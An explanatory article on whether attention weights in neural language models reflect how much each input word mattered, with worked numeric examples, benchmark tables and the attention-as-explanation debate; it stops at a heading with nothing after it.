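# When attention weights should track input importance: text classification, question answering and other language tasks

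## Attention weights, input importance and the kinds of task

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines the words of a text in unequal proportions. It computes a non-negative attention weight for each input word, and the weights sum to 1. The rest of the model then uses the weighted sum. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the version described below for machine translation. Earlier translation networks had to compress the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, which seemed likely to fail on long sentences.

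Input importance is how much each word contributed to a particular output. It depends on the whole model, from first layer to last, while attention weights belong to one layer in the middle, so the two may agree but are not guaranteed to. Suppose a model classifies a film review as "negative" and the word "dull" has a weight of 0.74. The weight alone doesn't show that the review was classified as negative because of "dull", even though the weights look like a ranking of how much each word mattered.

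### One attention layer, step by step

The encoder first turns each of the $n$ words into a vector $h_i$, a list of numbers. In the models of the mid-2010s, the encoder was usually a bidirectional recurrent network, which reads the text once in each direction and updates a running state at every word. The vector $h_i$ is the two states at word $i$, joined end to end, so it describes word $i$ and, to some degree, the words around it. Bahdanau and colleagues chose this design so that each vector would summarise both the preceding and the following words.

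The attention layer also needs a second vector, the query $q$, against which it scores each $h_i$. In the additive form of Bahdanau and colleagues, the whole layer is

$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i .$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $v$ are parameters that the model learns in training, and $\tanh$ squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The first expression gives each word a score $e_i$. The second, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1. The third gives the context vector $c$, the weighted sum of the encoded words, which goes on to a classifier or whatever else produces the output. In ordinary training nothing specifies which words ought to get weight. Training rewards correct outputs, and the weights are whatever helped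 to produce them. (A common alternative replaces the first expression with a dot product of $h_i$ and $q$, divided by the square root of the vectors' length.)

This small example uses hand-picked numbers to keep the arithmetic short. The text is "the film was dull" and the vectors have two coordinates. The first coordinate roughly records opinion and the second records whether the word names a thing. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ leave vectors unchanged, let $v = (3, 3)$, and let the query be $(0, 2)$.

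| Word | $h_i$ | Score $e_i$ | $\exp(e_i)$ | Weight $\alpha_i$ | Weight if the query is (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 2.89 | 18.0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| film | (0, 1) | 2.99 | 19.8 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| was | (0.1, 0) | 3.19 | 24.3 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| dull | (1, 0) | 5.18 | 177.1 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

For "dull", adding the query gives (1, 2), whose $\tanh$ is (0.762, 0.964). Three times the sum of these two coordinates is 5.18. The exponential for "dull" in the fourth column is 177.1 and the column adds up to 239.3, so the attention weight on "dull" is 177.1 divided by 239.3, or 0.74. The context vector is (0.75, 0.08). If the classifier multiplies the first coordinate by −3, ignores the second, and passes the result through the logistic function, the probability that the review is positive is about 0.10.

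A 2 in the query's second coordinate pushes every word's second coordinate onto the flat part of the $\tanh$ curve. Differences between words there almost vanish, so only the first coordinate separates them. With the query (2, 0), the second coordinate separates them instead, and "film" gets the top weight, although the sentence and the encoder are the same.

This second query also shows how weight and importance can differ. The context vector is now (0.09, 0.76) and the output is 0.43. "Film" has three quarters of the weight, but its only non-zero coordinate is the one that the classifier ignores, so its term in the classifier's sum is zero. If "film" is deleted and the other three vectors stay the same, however, the output drops to 0.24, because the softmax spreads the missing weight over the remaining words and the weight of "dull" rises from 0.08 to 0.35. "Film" therefore has no importance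 when measured by its term in the sum, but a good deal when measured by deletion. Both tests are reasonable, and the weight of 0.76 doesn't indicate which to use. Training would probably remove a mismatch this crude, since the query and classifier learn together, but the layer's design does not rule it out.

### Where the query comes from

The formula leaves open what $q$ is, and this is where language tasks differ.

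A sentiment classifier has only one text, the review, so the query has to come from somewhere else. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) made it a learned vector, which is initialized randomly, adjusted in training, and then the same for every review. They describe it as a fixed query, roughly "what is the informative word". They also call it the "context vector", but Bahdanau and colleagues had already used that name for the weighted sum, which is the sense to keep in mind. *Hierarchical Attention Generative Adversarial Networks for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2019) uses the same arrangement with a dot-product score.

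When the query is fixed, $W_2 q$ is a constant, so a word's score depends only on $h_i$. If "good" gets a large weight in one review and a small one in another, the encoder must have produced different vectors for "good" in the two reviews, because the query was the same.

In question answering, the question itself provides the query. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made questions from news articles by blanking out one name in a bullet-point summary, as in "X dedicated their fall fashion show to moms". They also replaced the names in each article with arbitrary markers and kept reshuffling them, so that a model had to use the article rather than general knowledge. Their Attentive Reader encodes the article and question with separate recurrent networks. The attention layer scores every word of the article against the encoded question,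 so a different question about the same article gives different weights. The model also combines the encoded question with the context vector before it predicts the answer, so the question affects the output directly as well as through the attention weights.

In translation, the query changes within a single example. A decoder, which is a second recurrent network, writes the translation one word at a time, and its state just before each new word serves as the query. Each output word therefore has its own set of weights and its own context vector, so a ten-word sentence with a twelve-word translation yields a grid of 120 weights. One grid plotted by Bahdanau and colleagues shows "European Economic Area" translated into French as "zone économique européenne". The weights for "zone" fall on "Area", two words later than the word order would suggest. In translation, it therefore makes sense to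 ask which input word mattered only for one output word at a time.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) sorts tasks into three kinds. Single-sequence tasks, such as sentiment or topic classification, assign one label to one input text. In pair-sequence tasks, the answer depends on two texts. These include question answering and natural language inference, where a model has to say whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In the paper's inference models, the encoded hypothesis is the query and the attention weights fall on the words of the premise. Generation tasks, such as translation and summarization, produce text as output.

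### Self-attention in transformers

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which arrange attention differently. In self-attention, each word's vector serves in turn as the query, and the layer scores it against the words of the same text, or only against the words so far if the model writes from left to right. Each layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads, with separate parameters, and passes the results to the next layer. BERT, a transformer that researchers often adapt to classification, has 12 layers of 12 heads in its smaller version. Even without the special markers that BERT adds to its input, a four-word text yields 12 × 12 × 16 = 2,304 weights, compared with four in the recurrent classifier above. An analyst who wants a single weight per word has to pick a layer and a head, average over them, or combine them in some other way, and the choice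 can change how the words rank. The query text and the scored text are also less clearly separated. When Vashishth and colleagues ran pair-sequence tasks on BERT, they joined the two texts into one sequence with a delimiter between them.

### Reading the weights as reasons

"The weights explain the output" can mean two things. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Terrible pacing, 2/10" as negative, and a display highlights "terrible". Most readers would find that explanation plausible. But if changing the rating to 9/10 flips the label, while replacing "terrible" with "superb" changes nothing, the explanation is unfaithful. Highlighting "2/10" would have been faithful. Asking people whether an explanation looks right tests only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires evidence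 about the model itself, such as what happens to its output when the input changes.

For several years, researchers mostly did not make this distinction when they examined attention. They usually displayed the weights as a heatmap, which prints the text and shades each word by its weight. Bahdanau and colleagues used their grids to see which source positions counted as more important for each translated word. Yang and colleagues presented attention as insight into which words and sentences contribute to a classification, and showed restaurant reviews with "delicious" and "amazing" shaded. Hermann and colleagues cautioned alongside their heatmaps that the vector at each word also holds information from far away in the article, so the weight on a shaded word may not refer to that word alone.

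Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the habit of treating attention weights as explanations. They argued that if the weights were faithful explanations, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They reported that neither held consistently for recurrent encoders. Their first example is a negative film review in which the trained model puts its weight on "waste". They constructed other weights that favour "was" and leave the prediction practically unchanged, and pointed out that the two words cannot both be responsible for it.

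Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for a substitute separately for each text, which leaves a great deal of freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second set of weights that gives the same output does not make the first one false. In their view, whether attention explains anything depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. But they called Jain and Wallace's work on the correlations convincing. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the large literature that grew out of this argument. They could point to only a few studies that treated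 attention as an explanation in models with several attention heads.

Vashishth and colleagues proposed that whether attention weights are informative depends on the task. They claimed that the weights are informative when the layer computes them from two vectors that both depend on the input, as in question answering and translation. In single-sequence tasks the query is fixed, and they argued that the layer is then better understood as a gate. The proposal would explain why people who looked at different tasks formed opposite impressions. Wiegreffe and Pinter had experimented only on classification, and Jain and Wallace had left out translation because interpretability seemed to matter less to people there. But Jain and Wallace had also measured question answering and inference, so anyone who accepts the proposal must also explain the correlations they found on those tasks.

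## What counts as the correct importance signal in each task

To test whether attention weights track importance, researchers need a second set of importance scores to treat as correct. Jain and Wallace computed theirs from the model itself, using gradients and leave-one-out. Others have used words that people marked as important, sentences that annotators listed as evidence, recordings of readers' eye movements, or datasets built with a known answer. These standards measure different things, so attention weights can agree with one and not another even when nothing is wrong with the model.

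| Standard | What one records for each word | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The change in the output when the word is gone | Whether the output depends on the word being there |
| Gradient importance | The size of the output's derivative with respect to the word | How strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the word's vector |
| Rationale | Whether a person marked the word | What justifies the correct answer to a reader |
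| Supporting fact | Whether the word is in a sentence that annotators listed as evidence | Which sentences the answer follows from |
| Gaze | How long readers looked at the word | Where people spend time while doing the task |
| Planted ground truth | Whether the word belongs to a rule that the experimenter built into the data | What a model has to use to score well |

Leave-one-out and gradient importance are about which inputs the model used, while rationales, supporting facts and gaze are about which inputs a person would use. Planted ground truth comes closest to covering both, but only if the model has learned the planted rule.

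### Deleting words and taking gradients

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the text $x$. Let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the same text without word $i$, and let $x_i$ be the input vector of word $i$. Then

$$\text{leave-one-out}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}), \qquad \text{gradient importance}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert .$$

Leave-one-out takes one extra run of the model per word. Each run includes the whole model, encoder and all, so the score covers every route by which the word affects the output, not just the one through the attention weights. Gradient importance takes a single backward pass. A common variant multiplies the derivative by the word's vector to estimate how much the output would change if that vector shrank to zero. Jain and Wallace used this variant, according to *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten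 and colleagues, 2021).

The gradient estimate can be far off. Suppose one word adds 4 to the score that goes into a logistic function, and nothing else in the text contributes. The output is 0.98 with the word and 0.50 without it, so leave-one-out gives 0.48. But the function is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of about 0.018, so the derivative times the input gives only 0.07. If the score were a sum of contributions from several words, this slope would shrink all their gradients by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged. In a deep network the slopes can differ from word to word, so the ranking can change too. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that people usually care about removing a feature or changing it substantially, while ordinary training does not push a model to be linear over changes that large.

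Deleting a word can leave text such as "The film was", which is unlike the reviews a classifier was trained on. Replacing a word with a random token has the same problem. Madsen and colleagues argue that the measured effect then reflects how the model extrapolates to strange input rather than the word's role in the intact text.

Leave-one-out and gradient scores can both fail when evidence is repeated. Suppose a review calls a film dull, clumsy, shrill, tedious and witless, and any one of these words is enough for the classifier. Removing one word leaves the output unchanged, so all five get a leave-one-out score of zero, the same as "the". *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the same failure when researchers remove features one after another. If either of two inputs is enough, the test wrongly treats the first one removed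 as useless. The gradient is also close to zero if the output has levelled off. Attention weights of 0.19 on each of the five words would be a sensible account of this classifier, but leave-one-out could not confirm it because its scores are zeros or noise.

### What people mark

A rationale is the set of words or sentences that a person marks as sufficient grounds for the correct answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes sufficient rationales from comprehensive ones, which contain all the evidence for the answer. In the review with five damning words, any one of those words is a sufficient rationale, and the comprehensive rationale contains all five. An attention weight of 0.95 on "dull" would pick out a sufficient rationale but miss the other four words in the comprehensive one.

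Human rationales justify the correct answer, regardless of how the model reached it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can be right because of a grammatical quirk that happens to correlate with the label. No annotator would mark that quirk, so agreement with human rationales is evidence of plausibility only.

In natural language inference, even a careful annotator can't rank the words by importance. Suppose the premise is "the man is asleep" and the hypothesis is "the man is awake". The contradiction depends on both "asleep" and "awake", and removing either word removes it. Neely and colleagues ask which of two such words is more important, and there is no good answer. They argue that many rankings can be equally faithful, and many equally plausible, which is why collections of rationales normally mark each word only as important or not. Any measure that requires an order between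 the two words will penalise an arbitrary choice.

Yes-or-no marks remove that problem, but the marked words may be in text that the attention weights don't cover. The annotators of e-SNLI, an inference dataset with rationales, had to highlight at least one word in each text for a contradiction and at least one word in the premise for an entailment. For a neutral pair, which is neither, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. In the inference models of Vashishth and colleagues, however, the attention weights fall only on the premise. They can fall on "asleep" in the premise but not on "awake" in the hypothesis, and on a neutral pair they can't fall on any highlighted word. A poor match in these cases comes from the position of the attention layer and would occur no matter how well the weights reflected the model's use of the premise.

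Question answering offers the clearest human standard because one sentence often contains the answer. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, repeats an example from Jain and Wallace: "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden. Where is Sandra?" The second sentence is clearly the supporting fact. The trained model put its largest weight on "garden" in that sentence, as one would hope. Jain and Wallace then moved the weight to "garden" in John's sentence, and the output stayed almost the same.

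If the supporting fact is the standard, the trained weights are right and the altered ones are wrong. Leave-one-out scores, however, might not match the trained weights. If the model can pick up "garden" from either sentence, deleting Sandra's "garden" may leave the answer unchanged, so the word with the largest weight would get a score near zero.

The importance signal is less clear when the answer depends on a chain of facts. Consider "Sandra went to the garden. Sandra put down the milk. Where is the milk?" Both sentences are supporting facts, and neither is more important because the answer requires both. The first contains the answer but shares no content word with the question, so "milk" is the easier match when the encoded question is the query. A recurrent encoder may also have carried "garden" forward into the vector at "milk". If so, the model could put nearly all its weight on "milk"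 and still answer "garden". Its attention weights would then cover only one of the two annotated facts and miss the one that contains the answer.

### Attention on the ERASER benchmark

ERASER puts attention weights through both kinds of test, human and model-based, on the same examples. It brings together seven datasets with human rationales:

- Evidence Inference has articles about medical trials, and the model must infer whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome.
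- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.
- Movie Reviews has positive and negative reviews.
- FEVER has claims to check against source texts.
- MultiRC has questions whose answers depend on several sentences.
- CoS-E has multiple-choice questions that need common sense.
- e-SNLI has the inference pairs described above.

The average text has 16 tokens in e-SNLI and 4,761 in Evidence Inference. DeYoung and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well annotators agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Kappa ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 on FEVER, although the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. They had no repeated annotations for Evidence Inference.

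Their model passes the text through BERT and then a bidirectional recurrent network, and a single additive attention layer combines the resulting vectors. For Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose texts were too long for BERT, they used fixed word vectors instead. They compared the attention weights with gradient scores, random scores, and LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs.

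To measure agreement with people, they computed precision and recall at every cut-off in each ranking. Precision is the share of words above the cut-off that belong to the human rationale, and recall is the share of the rationale that falls above the cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and, for a random ranking, roughly the share of words that people marked.

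Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are their measures of faithfulness. If $r$ stands for the words that a method ranks highest,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

A large comprehensiveness score means that the model becomes less confident when those words are removed. A small sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because it means that those words alone nearly reproduce the original output. DeYoung and colleagues averaged both scores over several cut-offs, up to the top 50% of tokens. Because comprehensiveness removes words in groups, it can detect the five damning words that leave-one-out misses, but only at cut-offs that remove all five. The table gives DeYoung and colleagues' results for agreement and comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

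| Dataset | Agreement: attention | Gradient | LIME | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
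| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention agrees best with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets, but it has a lower comprehensiveness score than gradients and LIME on all seven. The contrast is most striking on Evidence Inference, where the attention weights match the human evidence far better than chance, yet removing the words with the most weight doesn't change the output. DeYoung and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a sign that attention may give plausible explanations that aren't faithful.

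Agreement scores are meaningful only in comparison with the random baseline. In CoS-E, people marked so much of each short question that random importance scores reach an agreement of 0.594, so the 0.606 on CoS-E isn't evidence of better agreement than the 0.506 on Evidence Inference.

The comprehensiveness scores are also not conclusive. The Evidence Inference model performed poorly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.43, and DeYoung and colleagues note that rankings differ only marginally on these measures in such cases. LIME learns from what happens when words are missing, so a test that removes words favors LIME.

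The results don't follow the split between single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks that Vashishth and colleagues proposed. Attention most clearly beats random scores on faithfulness in Movie Reviews, the only single-sequence dataset in the collection. Its sufficiency score is 0.097, against 0.330 for random scores (lower is better). On e-SNLI, a pair-sequence task, attention does worse than random scores, with 0.583 against 0.487. These results count against the proposal, but they aren't a clean test of it, because BERT and the recurrent network mix information between words before the attention layer. DeYoung and colleagues think this mixing is likely why attention weights are hard to interpret as statements about input words.

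### Where readers look

Annotators can mark words they hardly used or forget ones they did use. Eye tracking avoids relying on their reports by measuring the share of looking time each word received, which can serve as a human counterpart to attention weights. But looking time also reflects difficulty. Readers linger at the ends of sentences, where they work out the meaning of the whole sentence, and on rare words, so they may look at an unusual surname for a long time even if it isn't evidence for their answer.

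Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, recorded 23 native English speakers who read film plots and answered questions about them. The study included older models, which were recurrent networks and convolutional networks (which read text through short sliding windows), and a newer transformer, XLNet. It used 32 plots of roughly 200 to 250 words. Most of the older models had failed to find the right answer on half of the plots, and most had succeeded on the other half.

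For each plot, they normalized the gaze counts into a distribution $H$ that sums to 1, as attention weights do, and compared it with the models' weights $M$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i H_i \log(H_i/M_i)$. This is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They then tested whether the divergence correlated with how many of the nine best models of each type answered correctly. The rank correlation was −0.73 for the recurrent networks and −0.72 for the convolutional ones, so more models answered correctly on plots where their attention was closer to human gaze. For XLNet it was −0.16, which was not statistically significant. XLNet was nevertheless the most accurate, with 91% on the validation questions against 84% and 83%, and its weights were significantly less like human gaze than those of the recurrent networks.

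The missing correlation for XLNet is weaker evidence than it looks. Sood and colleagues picked the plots so that the older models would sometimes fail, but XLNet answered nearly every question correctly, which left almost no variation to correlate. They also reduced XLNet's many sets of weights to one number per word by taking the largest value for each token in the last layer, and another method might have given different distances. The comparison shows that a model can answer well with weights that look less like human reading. It doesn't show which words XLNet relied on, so a mismatch with gaze can't count against the faithfulness of its weights.

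For text classification, Bibal and colleagues list Sen and colleagues (2020) among the studies that involve people. Sen and colleagues compared attention in recurrent networks with the words that crowd workers highlighted in Yelp reviews, rather than with eye movements. Unlike eye movements, highlights don't mix difficulty with importance, but they again depend on what people report.

### Planting the answer in the data

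With planted ground truth, the experimenter decides which words matter. For tasks with two labels, Zhou and colleagues first weaken the existing evidence by keeping each example's label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then add a feature that follows the resulting labels. Without that feature, no classifier can expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$.

Suppose someone does this to film reviews with $r = 0.5$ and inserts the invented word "zorp" into every review whose new label is positive. The original words no longer help predict the label. If a model labels at least 95 of 100 new test reviews correctly, it has almost certainly learned to use "zorp", because a model that ignored the word would have less than a 1 in $10^{22}$ chance of scoring that well. A person who knows the rule and a model that has learned it would identify the same word as important.

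The accuracy check is essential because a model can do without a planted feature. In one earlier image dataset, dogs and birds each appeared against their own kind of background, and the dataset's makers treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these images did well on the animal alone, the background alone and both together. The model could therefore use either one, so an explanation that highlighted the dog might have been right.

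For text classification, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a protocol with a similar check. The experimenter takes real examples, inserts a shortcut such as a single word, lets the shortcut determine the label, and mixes these examples into the original data. The experimenter then trains two models with the same architecture, one on the original data and one on the mixture. Both should do about equally well on the original test set. A second test set, in which every example contains a shortcut, shows whether the model trained on the mixture has learned it. Only after these checks, the experimenter compares the top of each importance ranking with the inserted words.

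Even when a model has learned a planted feature, the part of the input that deserves credit can be surprising. Zhou and colleagues describe images with a watermark along the top edge for one class and the bottom edge for the other. A model could use only the top edge and treat a missing watermark as a sign of the second class, so it would be correct to credit an empty top edge. They therefore count every place that any watermark could occupy. In the film reviews, the model gives a negative label because "zorp" is missing, but the attention weights must still sum to 1 over the words that are present, even though none of them is the reason for the label.

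Planted data can also test the importance measures that attention is usually judged against. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers with $r = 0.5$ and examined the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They tried five importance methods, including plain gradients, and none consistently put nearly all its credit on the planted region. The best was SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution across combinations of features. It put 69% of its credit inside regions that covered 40% of the image. The experiment used images rather than text, but it gives reason not to assume that the gradient is right whenever it disagrees with attention.

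The main weakness of planted data is that they are artificial. Chaszczewicz cautions that the method that best recovers a known answer may not work best on real data. One invented word that decides the label is much easier to identify than five damning adjectives that together do the same.

### Faithfulness as a correct prediction

Madsen and colleagues (2026) define the faithfulness of an importance method relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, which makes some of these disagreements easier to resolve. A faithful method must meet two conditions. Agreement requires its scores to predict how much each intervention changes the output, with an error of at most $\xi$. Validity requires the model's training to have prepared it for the altered inputs. Madsen and colleagues trained their own language model, Steerling-8B, on partly masked text so that it would meet the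 validity condition when words are masked.

Under this definition, leave-one-out scores can be faithful for some interventions and unfaithful for others. In the review with five damning words, each word scores zero, which correctly predicts the effect of removing any one of them. Adding the scores to predict the effect of removing all five also gives zero, which is badly wrong.

Attention weights predict a change in the output only with a rule for converting them. The rule that removing a word lowers the output in proportion to its weight fails in the previous section's small example with the query (2, 0). There, deleting "film" lowers the probability of a positive review, while deleting "dull" raises it from 0.43 to 0.49. Both weights are positive, so no fixed multiple of them can predict one drop and one rise. At most, the weights could predict the sizes of the changes or their order.

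A second definition is meant for large language models that receive a question along with outside information, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, withhold one piece of information and sample four new answers. The piece is influential if the model originally gave the answer it pointed to and at most one of the four new answers matches that answer. If three or four match, the piece is not influential. They state that this measures dependence, not internal reliance. A passage that confirms what the model would have answered anyway counts as non-influential, even if the model made heavy use of it, just as each of the five damning words gets a leave-one-out score of zero.

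They also tested whether models can report this influence. Eleven frontier models had to state whether their answers relied on a user's suggestion. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

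## Measured correlations, and what a rank correlation can show

Jain and Wallace tested on twelve datasets whether attention weights correlate with two other measures of word importance, gradients and leave-one-out. For every test example, they ranked the words by all three measures and calculated how closely the attention ranking agreed with each of the other two.

Seven of the datasets are for text classification. They contain single sentences from film reviews (SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets that may mention a bad reaction to a drug, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, news stories about business or world affairs, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for diabetes and one for types of anemia. Four are for question answering. One uses the CNN news articles of Hermann and colleagues, and the other three are tasks from bAbI, a collection of artificial stories like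 the one about Sandra and the garden. Questions in the three bAbI tasks take one, two and three supporting facts to answer, respectively. The last dataset is SNLI, which is for inference.

The main model has a bidirectional recurrent encoder and one additive attention layer. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained a model with an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector without using the other words. Replacing additive attention with dot-product attention gave broadly similar results.

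They computed the gradient with the attention weights held fixed. A word can affect the output through the vectors that the attention layer averages or through the weights themselves, and this gradient measures only the first effect. They argue that this choice is natural because it shows how the output reacts to a small change in a word while it keeps its weight in the heatmap. Leave-one-out measures both effects, because the softmax recomputes the weights for the shortened text. In the earlier example with the query (2, 0), "film" therefore has no importance by this gradient but a good deal by deletion.

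### Kendall's tau on four words

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders, then for $n$ words without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Jain and Wallace calculated tau for each example and then took the mean.

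Here is the calculation for "the film was dull" with the query (0, 2), where the model gives the negative label a probability of 0.905. The deletions leave the other words' vectors unchanged.

| Word | Attention weight | Probability of "negative" after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.075 | 0.919 | +0.015 |
| film | 0.083 | 0.921 | +0.016 |
| was | 0.102 | 0.922 | +0.017 |
| dull | 0.740 | 0.529 | −0.375 |

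Jain and Wallace ignored the direction of the change. Ranked by size alone, the words are in the order "dull", "was", "film", "the", which matches the attention ranking, so tau is 1. The previous section's definition of leave-one-out keeps the sign, so the three filler words get small negative scores, which reverses their order. The three pairs that include "dull" then agree with the attention ranking and the other three disagree, so tau is 0.

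In both versions, "dull" is by far the most important word. The difference between perfect correlation and none comes entirely from three words whose deletion hardly affects the output. Tau counts a swap of "the" and "film" as heavily as a swap of "the" and "dull".

### The correlations by task

The table gives the mean tau that Jain and Wallace reported. Where they separated the examples by label, it gives the range of the means.

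| Dataset | Mean length in words | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
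| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

With the recurrent encoder, the gradient correlations are between 0.17 and 0.30 for question answering. They are between 0.35 and 0.47 for six of the seven classification datasets, and lower only for the newsgroup posts. One would expect question answering to have the higher correlations, because the answer is often in one identifiable sentence. The query also comes from the question, and Vashishth and colleagues claim that attention weights are informative under this condition.

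Tau varies considerably around these means. On SST the standard deviation across reviews is about 0.2, so values of 0.2 and 0.6 are both ordinary. The recurrent model also did poorly on some tasks, answering 64% of the CNN questions correctly and only 48% of the two-fact bAbI questions. A model that often fails to find the answer may have no stable set of important words for attention to match.

Jain and Wallace also report that the correlation was statistically significant for 99% of the CNN articles but only 46% of the one-fact bAbI stories. They note that significance depends largely on the length of the text. With 761 words, a tau of 0.20 is about eight standard errors from zero, so significance on a long text means only that the rankings are not completely unrelated.

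### What agreement on a few words is worth

Tau can be low even when two rankings agree about every word that matters. Suppose that they put the same $k$ words on top, in the same order, and that the remaining words are in random order. Every pair with at least one of the top $k$ words agrees, and the other pairs cancel out on average. The expected tau is therefore the share of pairs that include a top word:

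$$E[\tau] = \frac{n(n-1) - (n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{k(2n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

This calculation is not in Jain and Wallace's paper, but it helps interpret their results. For $k = 1$, the expected tau simplifies to $2/n$. In an eight-word story where only one word matters, perfect agreement on that word gives an expected tau of 0.25, close to the 0.23 they measured on one-fact bAbI. In a 761-word CNN article, the same agreement gives 0.003. Agreement on the ten most important words would still give only 0.03, and agreement on the top 80 would be needed to reach the measured 0.20.

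So a low tau on a long article with a short answer is roughly what one should expect, even from attention weights that pick out the answer perfectly. But tau can't show whether the weights picked it out. For example, two rankings of eight words might be identical except that one puts the other's top word last. They disagree about the most important word, yet 21 pairs of words are in the same order and 7 are reversed, so tau is 0.5. If the rankings agreed on the top word but ordered the other seven at random, the expected tau would be only 0.25.

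The match with bAbI is also less certain than it looks, because the reported length of 8 words is doubtful. In an eight-word text, tau has to reach about 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level. With a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19, far fewer than the reported 46% of stories could have reached that. If the stories had about 30 words, agreement on a single word would give a tau of 0.07, and a tau of 0.23 would correspond to agreement on the top four words.

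Length alone doesn't explain the differences between tasks either. The discharge summaries are more than twice as long as the CNN articles, but their correlations are about twice as high. Jain and Wallace suggest that the agreement is better because a few highly reliable words indicate diabetes, but a few words can't raise tau that much. In a summary of 1,858 words, perfect agreement on ten of them adds only 0.01 to tau. A tau of 0.38, the mean for patients with diabetes, would require agreement on about the top 400 words, and the mean for patients without diabetes is even higher, at 0.47. Both rankings must therefore order hundreds of minor words similarly, which does little to explain why the model predicted diabetes.

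### Two replies to the noise objection

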